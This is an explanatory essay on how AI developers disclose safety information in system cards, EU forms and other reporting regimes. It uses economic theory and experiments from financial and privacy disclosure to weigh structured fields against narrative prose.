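# Structured and narrative disclosure of AI safety information

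## What AI developers disclose, to whom and in what form

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how safe those models are. The law requires some of these documents, and companies publish others voluntarily. The readers include engineers who build products on a model, regulators, journalists, customers and auditors. Auditors are independent parties who check a developer's safety claims or its compliance with the law, often with access to information that is not public. Most of what these readers get is narrative disclosure, which is continuous prose whose order, wording and coverage the author chooses. Structured disclosure puts information in fixed fields with set definitions, so the same item appears in the same place in every report.

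To check a claim such as "this new model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon", a reader has to find the test behind it and work out which version of the model was tested, who ran the test, and what score would have counted as a bad result. To see whether things are getting better or worse, she has to do the same for the previous model. Structured documents might make this work faster or more accurate, but nobody appears to have tested that directly on AI safety documents, so most of the evidence comes from fields with a longer history of disclosure, such as company accounts and medicine.

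### What "structured" can mean

People use the word for at least three properties, and a document can have one of them without the others.

Fixed headings are the weakest form of structure. Every report has a chapter on cybersecurity, for example, so readers know where to look, but each author decides what goes in it.

Fixed fields with definitions give the author less discretion over what to report. Each field holds one item and has a rule for what counts as an answer, such as "computation used for training, in floating point operations, to two significant figures". A request like "tell us about training" is too open to count as a field.

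Machine-readable encoding means that software can extract each item without interpreting prose. A document can have fixed fields without such encoding, as a paper tax return does. Encoding may also cover only part of a document, such as the title and date of a web page whose main text is an unstructured essay.

A schema is the list of fields, data types and permitted values that a structured record must follow. A tag is a label that identifies a number or passage to software as a particular defined item. The best-known tagging system is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required for company accounts since 2009. In an XBRL filing, the revenue figure carries a tag that identifies it as revenue, together with the company, period and currency. A program can therefore collect revenue from thousands of filings without anyone opening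 them.

### System cards

The system card grew out of the model card, which was originally a short document describing a model's intended use, performance and limits. Developers publish a system card with each major model to report the model's capabilities, the safety tests they ran and the safeguards they added, and they decide the layout themselves.

Anthropic's system cards are long. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, ends on page 194, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ends on page 212. Second-hand counts for other Anthropic cards are 150 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 (the blogger dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025), 244 for Claude Mythos Preview (Ars Technica's *AI on the couch*, 2026) and 319 for the card of June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the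 software vendor Bike4Mind). Google divides its disclosure between documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, it issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the AI commentator thezvi.

The page totals somewhat overstate how much someone interested in safety has to read. In the 212-page card, the chapters on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) run from page 14 to page 138, which is still about 125 pages. The rest contains the summary and introduction, a chapter on the model's own welfare, ordinary benchmark results, and an appendix that includes a list of blocked websites.

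Anthropic's July and September cards have the same nine numbered chapters with the same titles, but the entries within those chapters differ. The July contents list has entries for a cybersecurity benchmark called CyScenarioBench, for cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and for the model's overconfidence. The September list omits all three and adds entries on whether the model copies answers and whether it favours its own work.

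The default test conditions changed too. Unless a passage specifies otherwise, Anthropic's July results come from the final version of the model with safeguards on. For the September card, Anthropic chose case by case between Fable 5.1, which has the full safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, and noted each choice. The executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model "with more permissive safeguards", but page 12 describes it as having "no safeguards". These descriptions may both be right, if the first refers to the product and the second to the version tested. To compare results between the cards, a reader has to find the default conditions on page 11 of the July card and page 12 of the September card, and work out whether Mythos 5.1 had any safeguards during testing.

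Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models and explains how the safeguards fit together. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic rates catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible" and refers readers to the latest Risk Report for the reasons.

System cards also change after publication. One day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. It listed both changes in a log at the front of the card, which is good practice but doesn't help readers who rely on a saved copy of the first version.

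Developers have tried some lighter structure. OpenAI publishes its cards on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub, as well as in PDF files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate pages for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads), hallucinations and a couple of dozen other topics, so an auditor can link to the exact passage she is disputing. The findings are often still written as sentences, even where they would fit in a table. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a passage from a November 2026 card in which OpenAI determines that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets "High" for AI self-improvement. Each finding has a model, a risk category and a level on a fixed scale.

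Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a summary table for Claude Opus 4.7, with named fields such as release date, acceptable uses and access. The "Benchmarked Capabilities" field refers readers to section 8 of the system card, so they can find the field where they expect it but still have to read the prose for the information.

Outsiders have started to organize the information in model cards. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* presents several AI companies' model cards as a deck of trading cards, so visitors can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

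### The European forms

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to document their general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many different applications. It sets further requirements for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

The *Model Documentation Form*, an appendix to the Code, is the closest thing to a schema that developers in this field currently fill in. Each item has three boxes, one each for the AI Office (the EU's supervisor for these models), national authorities, and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products). A cross marks who may receive the item, and several facts are given more precisely to some recipients than to others.

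| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Size of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | not supplied |
| Training time | days | one of four ranges | not supplied |
| Training computation | two significant figures | order of magnitude | not supplied |

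Other fields take short prose, with a recommended length of 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and each request must include a legal basis and a purpose and be limited to what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, and the form has no column for the public.

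The form also has no field for safety test results. The closest item is a description of how the provider screened training data for illegal material and bias.

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must document all the information that the form covers, but they "may choose to complete" the form itself, so they could comply by presenting the same facts in an essay. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, is stricter than the legal text and says the documentation "must follow" the form. Neither text prescribes tags or a file format. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years and answer follow-up questions from downstream providers within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The Code also encourages them to consider making some of the documentation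 public.

Safety findings go into a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories must submit before release, but only for models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report should document how the provider identified and analysed risks, what it did to reduce them, how the model behaves, what external evaluators found and what has changed. Signatories publish a summary where one is needed to reduce risks. The European regime's most tightly structured fields cover parameter counts and computing power, while disclosure about whether a model is dangerous is largely narrative.

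Providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their model's training data in the format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's template is only partly structured. It has yes-or-no boxes and boxes for the size of the training data. The middle box for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so two models whose training text differs by a factor of several thousand can tick the same one. The Commission chose these "very broad ranges" to protect trade secrets. Some definitions are much more precise. A public dataset counts as "large", and must be named, if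 it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and providers may not split a dataset to get below this threshold. Much of the rest is free description because, under the law, the template should let providers answer in narrative form. The Commission aims to offer the template as an online form, which would make it easier to collect the answers in one database, but the notice contains no tagging scheme.

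### The Hiroshima questionnaire and the American state laws

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process uses a voluntary questionnaire with open questions. Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI have been able to answer it since February 2025, and the OECD, which administers it, publishes the answers. The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, including sections on risk identification, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. It sets no page limit or format for the answers.

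Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one wrote mostly about particular models and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the other ten combined roles or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to outside pages, and about a third answered some questions by pointing to their own earlier answers. One stated aim of the exercise was to make risk measures comparable, but the common headings didn't achieve this, because under the same question one company described its corporate policy and another described a product.

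There is a case for the loose format, however. The participants included 18 large enterprises and three with fewer than ten employees, from model developers to telecoms operators and data suppliers, and several marked questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues point out that a single rigid form could have been irrelevant to some of these organisations, impossible for others, or misleading. A form with precise fields works best when the things it describes are alike. It would probably suit frontier models from five or six companies, but it may not suit the governance of organisations as different as a telecoms operator and a three-person start-up.

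American states have chosen to require published reports. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release such a model. The report must include information such as the release date and intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act sets no template, and developers can provide the same information in a larger document such as a system card. New York and Illinois have passed their own reporting requirements, and Illinois also requires an independent audit.

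A company that sells worldwide has to satisfy all of these regimes. Anthropic uses a single Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says is its framework for both the Californian act and the EU Code. A common set of fields could reduce the work if regulators agreed on one. As long as each regulator accepts prose, it is easier for the developer to write one long document that covers everything, and readers have to find the relevant part themselves.

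### One result written twice

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A developer tests its new model, Halyard 3, for dangerous biological knowledge. In a system card the result might read like this:

> We tested Halyard 3 on 120 questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols that we wrote with an outside biosecurity firm. It answered 61% correctly, somewhat more than Halyard 2 and close to the experts we consulted. Written questions do not measure hands-on laboratory skill, and our safeguards block most such requests. We therefore do not believe that Halyard 3 crosses our threshold for serious uplift, and we will continue to monitor this area closely.

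And this is the same result as a record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Halyard 3, pre-release version of 4 March |
| Evaluator | developer's own staff |
| Test | protocol troubleshooting, version 2, 120 questions |
| Settings | one attempt per question, no web search |
| Score | 61% (73 of 120) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval, 52% to 70% |
| Threshold | 65%, set before the test |
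| Safeguards | off during the test |

Readers of the paragraph can easily miss who ran the test. The outside firm helped write the questions, so a hurried reader may think it also did the testing. The sentence about safeguards is so close to the score that the model seems to have been tested with them on, when they were off. The paragraph mentions a threshold without giving the number, and it gives no margin of error. The record shows that the score of 61% is below the 65% threshold but that the margin of error extends above it, so 120 questions were too few to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

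One commentator, thezvi, has run into the same gaps. He has strong opinions but has read a great many of these cards. He complains that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon often gave scores where he "had no way to tell what they meant", and that it switched between predecessors in its comparisons so that the new model always came out ahead. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he asks what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold in a later Anthropic card. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's rate of harmless responses as "slightly lower" than its predecessor's but gives neither rate, so a reader of the summary can't tell how large the difference is.

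The record also has gaps. It has no place for what may be the paragraph's most important sentence, the admission that written questions do not capture hands-on skill, and it leaves out the comparison with experts. Someone at the company chose the 65% threshold, but the table gives no reasons for the choice, so the threshold looks like a fact. Readers may also conclude too quickly that the model passed because 61 is less than 65. A comment box would help a little, and the EU's training-data template has several, all optional.

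Omissions are easier to see in the record than in the paragraph. If the developer had never calculated an interval, the record would have a blank beside "Uncertainty" that anyone could ask about, while the paragraph would look the same as it does now.

The record described so far has fixed fields but no machine-readable encoding. If every developer attached the same tags to the same eight items, a program could search all the companies' results in seconds and list those whose interval includes the threshold. The list would be useful only if the companies defined "score" the same way. One company might count a model's first attempt at each question, while another might count the best of ten.

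## Theory: how the cost of reading decides what is learned from a disclosure

An outsider could probably check the invented Halyard 3 result in about an hour. A 200-page system card contains many such results, and most readers have a few days for it at best. Herbert Simon wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it.

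*Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), a blog post with long extracts from his talk, adds the point that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. Simon asked friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including their reading time, and the answer usually alarmed them. He also argued that a new office or computer system that handles information saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A safety template could fail that test if a regulator introduces a 60-field form and readers still need the whole system card to make sense of it, because they would then have more to read than before.

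The economist Martin Shubik, who took part in the discussion after the talk, agreed that the best information system isn't necessarily the one that processes the most data. For example, he thought that full financial detail was not the best protection for the average stockholder (*Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World*, blog post, 2018).

### The same facts in a different form

The layout of a document matters to a regulator only if it changes what people believe. In the standard models of financial reporting it can't, because economists assumed that investors use all public information, however a company presents it. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002) dropped that assumption in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*.

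In their model, everything relevant about a company is public, but each investor has only some probability of noticing any one item, and a fraction *f* of investors miss it. An investor who misses an item still reasons correctly from what she noticed, but fills the gap with a simple assumption. She may count a cost in a footnote as zero, or assume that two divisions are growing at the same rate when they are not.

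Attentive investors can see that the share price is wrong and bet against it. The bets are risky, so they stop before they have fully corrected it, and the price settles at a weighted average:

price = κ × (inattentive investors' valuation) + (1 − κ) × (attentive investors' valuation)

The weight κ rises with *f*, and equals *f* if both groups think the shares equally risky.

Hirshleifer and Teoh apply this to share options for managers, which American companies could at the time report in a footnote without deducting the cost from profit. The following example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Suppose a company earns $100 million this year, expects to earn $50 million next year, and then closes. Its managers hold options worth a tenth of these earnings, or $15 million, so the other shareholders can expect $135 million. Inattentive investors have a weight of 0.4.

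| How the company reports the options ($ million) | Attentive valuation | Inattentive valuation | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote only | 135 | 150 | 141 |
| Full $15 million deducted from this year's profit | 135 | 127.5 | 132 |
| $10 million deducted from this year's profit | 135 | 135 | 135 |

When the cost is in a footnote, inattentive investors overlook it and pay too much. When the full cost is deducted from profit, they see a profit of $85 million and expect next year's profit to be proportionally lower, although the $15 million already covers both years. They count part of the cost twice and pay too little, though this error is smaller than the one the footnote causes. The deduction that leads investors to the right price depends on how much of this year's profit carries over to the next. That varies between companies, so no single rule about how prominently to disclose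 a cost suits all of them.

The same approach supports splitting up totals. Suppose two divisions each earn $50 million, and one doubles its profit every year while the other stands still. Total profit rises from $100 million to $150 million in the first year. A reader who looks only at the total expects another 50% rise, to $225 million, but one who follows each division correctly expects $250 million. Similarly, a single index of a model's dangerous capabilities could hide a fast-rising cybersecurity score that separate fields would show.

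Part of the model does not carry over to AI safety, because an AI system's safety has no market price that averages the beliefs of careful and careless readers. One careful auditor could in principle correct everybody by publishing her findings. Hirshleifer and Teoh are sceptical that experts can solve the problem this way, because choosing a good expert takes attention and experts have limited attention too. They also concede that their general framework is "an approach rather than a refutable hypothesis". To test it, a researcher has to specify in advance which items readers will ignore. An experiment can do this by giving investors identical facts in different layouts.

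### When a published fact is still private

Reading a disclosure involves several kinds of work, and a better layout may help with only some of them. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, separate three costs:

- **Awareness** is the cost of knowing that a disclosure exists. An investor might watch a website for new filings, or skim an annual report for a particular footnote.
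- **Acquisition** is the cost of getting the item out of the document in a usable form.
- **Integration** is the cost of working out what the item implies for a decision. The more effort a reader puts into this, the more accurate her answer.

For the reader of a system card, awareness includes finding out that the developer corrected the card a day after publishing it. Acquisition includes turning back to page 11 to see whether the safeguards were on during a test. Integration means deciding whether a result of 61% is reassuring when the threshold is 65%.

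If nobody does the work of finding and interpreting a published fact, it stays private in practice. The theory of efficient markets defines public information as information that takes no effort or expense to process. Blankespoor and colleagues conclude that company reports aren't truly public by that definition. An investor who finds a figure in a footnote is doing much the same thing as one who pays for private research, and she expects to profit by trading on it. Someone who finds a weak test deep in a system card usually can't trade on it, so she has less reason to look than the investor does, unless an employer or a regulator pays her.

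The choice of remedy also depends on which cost needs lowering. According to Blankespoor and colleagues, making a disclosure easier to obtain lowers the costs of awareness and acquisition but does little to lower the cost of integration. They admit that the boundaries between the three are blurry. Their review covers investors in American shares, although they think the same costs probably apply to auditors and regulators.

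Suppose an auditor has 40 hours to check the claims in a system card. Each claim takes 15 minutes to locate and 45 minutes to judge, so she can check 40. If fixed fields cut the locating time to 3 minutes, she can check 50. Locating is five times as fast, but she checks only a quarter more claims because judging takes as long as before. Even if software located every claim instantly, she would finish only 53.

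The same saving helps much more when checks are easy. If judging whether a developer has reported a proper margin of error takes 5 minutes, she can check 300 claims instead of 120. Structure could also change how long judging takes. If seeing the threshold beside the score cuts judging from 45 minutes to 30, she checks 72 claims. If the form leaves out context and she spends an extra 12 minutes per claim recovering it, she is back to 40.

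She may also choose better claims to judge. Suppose the card makes 200 claims. Without the form, at 15 minutes each, she would need 50 hours to locate them all, so she has to start judging before she has seen everything, and the developer's ordering will influence what she picks. With the form, at 3 minutes each, she can look at all 200 in 10 hours and spend the other 30 hours judging 40 of them. She judges no more claims than she did without the form, but she can now pick the 40 that worry her most.

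We would learn little about the quality of an audit from an experiment that timed only how fast people find facts. Trials with auditors, doctors and safety reviewers are more useful if they also record whether the final judgement was right. Compulsory XBRL tagging of company accounts is relevant too, since tags mainly make figures easier to extract.

### Silence and the empty field

Besides having too much text to read, a reader has to deal with what a developer leaves out. An influential theory called unravelling holds that she needn't worry about these omissions. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

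Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and readers know this. If all ten keep quiet, readers assume an average score of 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. The silent companies now average 3, which makes publishing worthwhile for those with 4 and 5. The company with 3 publishes next, then the one with 2. Only the company with 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

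Real markets often don't behave like this, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review that concentrates on healthcare, education and finance. For example, before American law required salad dressing labels to state fat content, the brands that did so voluntarily were mostly low-fat. Once the others had to follow, the fattier dressings lost market share. *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) points out that shoppers would have learned nothing from the new labels if they had already been treating a missing figure as bad news.

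One explanation is that some sellers don't know their own quality. A developer that withholds a bad test result then looks the same as one that never ran the test. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh offer another explanation, that readers notice a number on the page more readily than they notice that a number is missing. This explanation applies even when every company knows its score and can publish it for free.

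In their model, a share *D* of readers take in a score when a company publishes it. A share *W* notice when a company withholds its score and work out why. Everyone else assumes the company is average. A company publishes if that gives readers a better average opinion of it, which means that

(1 − *D*) × average + *D* × own score

must be at least as large as

(1 − *W*) × average + *W* × average score of the silent companies.

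If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *D* is larger than *W*, every company scoring below a cut-off of 100 × (*D* − *W*) / (2*D* − *W*) does not publish its score. The table shows the results when 80% of readers take in published scores. The true average score is 50.

| Readers who notice silence | Companies that stay silent | Readers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60 |
| 20% | 43% | 57 |
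| 60% | 20% | 52 |
| 80% | none | 50 |

The bottom row shows unravelling, where readers are as likely to notice a company's silence as a disclosed number. In the rows above it, bad companies disclose nothing, and readers think the industry is better than it is.

Laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not suspicious enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because most never learn what a developer left out.

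Readers can notice when a required field is empty, such as a blank beside "Uncertainty" in the Halyard record, so in the model a required field should raise *W*. If the share of readers who notice silence rose from 20% to 60%, the share of silent companies would fall by more than half.

The word "required" matters because the model predicts less disclosure if a format makes published scores easier to see without exposing gaps, since a poor score then does more damage. Suppose only 20% of readers notice when a company publishes no score. If the share who take in published scores rises from 40% to 80%, the share of companies that publish none rises from 33% to 43%. A voluntary scheme in which developers tag only the results they choose to report could have this effect. *Disclosure and Investor Inattention* (Bertomeu, Hu and Liu, 2023) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which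 more attention from investors increases disclosure up to a point and then reduces it.

Readers can notice a blank field without understanding why it is blank. In a discussion of companies that give investors no profit guidance, *The Dog that Did Not Bark* distinguishes investors who are unaware of the information from those who don't think through why a company would act as it did. An empty field helps the unaware investors. The others might need more, for example a box where the developer must say whether it didn't run the test, is withholding the result, or considers the question irrelevant. Without that box, developers with bad results can still pass for ones that never tested.

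Silence isn't always bad news, either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. Silence can also have causes unrelated to readers' attention. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several qualities and customers want different things, a good or a bad producer may prefer to say nothing even if disclosure is free. If that is why developers keep quiet, more attentive readers may not persuade them to disclose, and only a legal duty would. Regulators' records could show how often companies leave required fields blank and whether anyone follows up. Studies of published AI documentation can show whether developers that use a template leave fewer gaps than those that write freely.

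### What fixed fields could make worse

The case for the empty field assumes that someone thought to include the field. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people given a list of possible causes of an event underestimate the chance that the cause is something else. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite this finding as a reason to think that readers don't allow for what they have missed. A list of risks might make a reader less likely to ask about a risk that isn't on it. For example, a form that a regulator finalized in July 2026 would have had no place for the new entries in Anthropic's September system card, such as the one on whether the model copies answers.

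Time spent reading listed items also leaves less time for unlisted ones. In one version of Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, each reader can attend to only one of two subjects. Requiring disclosure on one subject can then reduce voluntary disclosure on the other and leave readers with less accurate beliefs overall. A free-text box for other risks would help if people read it. Research on checklists in medicine and auditing is relevant here if the researchers plant problems that the checklist doesn't cover and count how many the users miss.

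Fixed fields also tell authors what readers will look at. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who use private information to raise their ratings at their customers' expense. Hirshleifer and Teoh's model suggests that this gets worse as a figure becomes more trustworthy. They consider managers who can publish their own adjusted version of profit alongside the official one. The adjustment is legitimate only in unusual years, when a one-off item distorts the official figure, but a manager can also make it in an ordinary year to raise the share price. She does so when the flattering adjustment is larger than

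1 / (λ × κ × ω)

where λ is how much she cares about the share price relative to her reputation, κ is the weight of inattentive investors and ω measures how good a guide to the company's value properly adjusted profit is. A larger ω lowers the bar, because a figure that investors rely on is more worth manipulating.

A well-designed safety score that everybody reads would be such a figure. Tight definitions limit how far a developer can manipulate it. If the form specifies one attempt per question, for example, a developer can't honestly report the best of ten. But it can still train its model on questions very similar to those in the test, which raises the score without making the model any safer. Regulators would see signs of this if scores improved while outcomes the form doesn't cover did not. Audits that compare structured filings with the underlying facts can catch cruder falsehoods.

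Tight definitions also have a drawback in the same model. The official profit figure is calculated by the same rule every year, even when the result is misleading. A manager who cares mostly about her reputation will correct for this in those years, and her own figure can be more accurate than the official one even if she shades it slightly upward. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite a study by Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman of the costs that companies left out of their adjusted profits. If the omissions were pure spin, the best forecast of future cash flow would put all of those costs back. It put back only a little over a quarter, so the companies' judgement contained real information as well as spin.

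A developer's commentary on its own tests may be similar, and a record like the one for Halyard 3 leaves most of it out. The American securities regulator pressed companies that reported adjusted profits to show how their own figure related to the official one. A safety form could do the same by putting the standard score next to the developer's interpretation and requiring the developer to explain any difference. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to give some reviewers the record, some the prose and some both, and compare their mistakes. A rougher check would be to count how often staff at agencies that have replaced prose filings with structured ones had to ask for the explanation that used to be in the text.

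## Experiments with investors and consumers

Three years before American companies had to tag their accounts in XBRL, the accounting researcher Frank Hodge told the Securities and Exchange Commission about an experiment he had run with two colleagues. He offered it as evidence that XBRL could help investors acquire and integrate financial information (Hodge 2006).

*Does Search-Facilitating Technology Improve the Transparency of Financial Reporting?* (Hodge, Kennedy and Maines, 2004) reports an experiment in which nonprofessional readers of company accounts made an investment decision. The companies accounted for managers' share options differently, and readers could miss the cost if a company had put it in a footnote. A search engine based on XBRL tags could show the footnote next to the related figures in the main statements. Many participants never used the search engine. Those who did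 were more likely to find the option cost, and they made different investment decisions from those who didn't.

### Who chooses to use the tool

The people who opened the search engine may simply have been more careful readers. Suppose 50 of 100 participants are careful readers and 50 are hurried. Careful readers find the footnote 80% of the time and hurried readers 20% of the time, whether or not they use the search engine. If 40 careful readers and 10 hurried ones open it, 68% of users find the footnote, more than double the 32% of non-users who do, even though the search engine has no effect.

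Low uptake matters to a regulator even if the tool works. If the tool raises a user's chance of finding the footnote from 30% to 60%, the overall rate rises to 45% when half of all readers use it, but only to 33% when one in ten does. Hodge and colleagues concluded that tools of this kind might need wide publicity.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning formats at random. Scarlata, Williams and Vagner (2019), in *Can XBRL Improve the Decision Processes and Decision Quality of Novices' Financial Analysis?*, did this with 102 students, who chose investments using either static PDF accounts or accounts with XBRL search and viewing features. The two groups' decisions were equally accurate. The XBRL group looked at less information and searched in a more directed way, so it scored higher on efficiency, defined as accuracy divided by effort.

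That helps readers who are short of time, but it isn't better judgement. The sample was also small. With about 51 people in each group, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is larger than roughly half a standard deviation. Scarlata and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Misplaced confidence in tagged data

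Another experiment compared tagged data with PDF files among retail investors, meaning people who invest their own money. The format didn't affect how well they found information in footnotes and used it in their decisions. Participants still thought of the tagged data as quick and "accurate". They needed to adjust the companies' financial ratios before comparing them, and the tagged data didn't help them see this.

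An invented example shows how a correct figure can mislead in this way. Two companies each have sales of $200 million and give their managers options worth $10 million. The first deducts the cost of the options and reports a profit of $20 million. The second discloses the cost only in a footnote and reports a profit of $24 million. Software that reads the tags calculates profit margins of 10% and 12%, so the second company looks better. If the reader deducts the second company's options as well, its margin falls to 7%.

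The tags and the software's arithmetic are all correct in this example, but the reader wrongly assumes that two figures with the same tag are comparable. She might have been more suspicious if she had copied the numbers from the accounts herself and come across the footnote. Readers of safety records could make the same mistake if developers allow their models different numbers of attempts at each question. A required field for the number of attempts would reveal the difference, but only to readers who check that field as well as the score.

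### Standard labels without the software

An XBRL viewer lets readers search, see related items side by side, and read every company's figures under the same labels. Henderson, Huerta and Glandon (2015), in *Standardizing the Presentation of Financial Data*, tested the effect of the labels alone. They gave 167 graduate business students the accounts of two hypothetical companies, with either labels from the official XBRL list or labels that the companies had customized. Some participants read the accounts on a screen, and 87 read them on paper, without any help from software. Everyone calculated six ratios for each company and then divided $10,000 between the two.

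People with standard labels got about 8.7 of the 12 ratios right, compared with 8.1 for people with customized labels. The improvement was clear for the first company, at roughly half a standard deviation, but for the second it was smaller and could have been chance. It came from the six ratios that used figures the customized labels could obscure, where people averaged 3.1 correct with standard labels and 2.7 with customized ones. There was no reliable difference on the other six, which the labels didn't affect.

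The group with standard labels also finished sooner and was more confident in its calculations, although the difference in confidence would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Here the extra confidence was at least partly justified, because the calculations were better. Reading on paper or on a screen made no difference to accuracy.

A participant who got every ratio right would have seen that the first company was the better investment. People with standard labels put somewhat more money into it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their numbers were more accurate without measurably improving their decisions, which fits the theory that making information easier to acquire does little to help people integrate it. A reviewer could likewise copy every test score correctly from a safety form and still misjudge the risk.

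### Tags on prose

Most safety information is prose, so a financial ratio is a poor proxy for it. The investor experiment with the most similar material is reported in *The impact of tagging qualitative financial information on investor decision making* (Arnold, Bedard and colleagues, 2012). It used Management's Discussion and Analysis, the part of an American annual report in which managers explain the company's results and prospects in their own words.

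Arnold and colleagues randomly assigned professional and nonprofessional investors to one of two versions with identical information. In the standard version, readers could jump to a section by selecting its title, as in a PDF with bookmarks. In the tagged version, they could use a more detailed hierarchy of labels to jump to smaller passages. Both groups assessed the company's risk and predicted its share price.

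The tags led nonprofessionals to search in a more directed way but did not change how professionals searched. In both groups, people's price predictions were more closely related to their risk assessments when they used the tagged version. This suggests that labels can help even experienced readers use a warning they might otherwise have read and then forgotten.

The two answers can be closely related even when both are wrong, as when someone exaggerates a risk and lowers her price forecast accordingly. For a system card, the comparable finding would be that reviewers who read a tagged passage about a weak safeguard were more likely to mention the safeguard in their verdict. Researchers would still have to check the verdict against what the safeguard could do.

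The experiment also offers a way to add structure without losing the explanation, because the tags left the managers' text unchanged. American regulators had excluded this kind of text from compulsory tagging because the available list of tags was too limited. It is easier to agree on a tag for "revenue" than on tags for everything a manager might say about next year, and AI safety prose would be hard to tag for the same reason.

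### Privacy policies

Privacy policies resemble system cards in some ways. They are long, companies write them in their own words, and most of the people they concern don't read them. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, tested three formats on 749 internet users in 2008. They recruited participants through Craigslist and personal contacts, and replaced the names of all six companies with "Acme". Each participant saw one policy in one format:

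- **Conventional prose**, as the company had published it.
- **A layered notice**, with a one-screen summary under standard headings and a link to the full policy. The company chose the text under each heading. Only two of the six companies had a notice of this kind, so the researchers used those and one that they had written themselves for a third company.
- **A standardized report**, which software generated from machine-readable tags describing the company's practices. Companies could add some free text.

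McDonald and colleagues showed the standardized report as a single flat page because people in earlier tests had rarely clicked to expand its details. The results therefore reflect the format rather than how well people can operate a viewer. The table shows how many participants answered each question correctly. Each question had three possible answers, so about 33% of guesses would be correct.

| Question | Prose | Layered notice | Standardized report |
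|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 78% | 95% |
| Is there a link for leaving the marketing list? | 56% | 47% | 75% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 61% | 57% | 60% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 39% | 28% | 61% |

Almost everyone could answer the cookie question from prose, because they only had to find the word "cookie". On the telemarketing question, readers did much better with the standardized report. One company's prose stated that the company might use customers' information for "marketing purposes" but did not mention telephones, and 42% of its readers answered correctly. The standardized report for the same company stated that the company might telephone people to market products unless they opted out, and 82% answered correctly. Readers took an average of 5.5 minutes to answer this question with the standardized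 reports and 8.2 minutes with prose.

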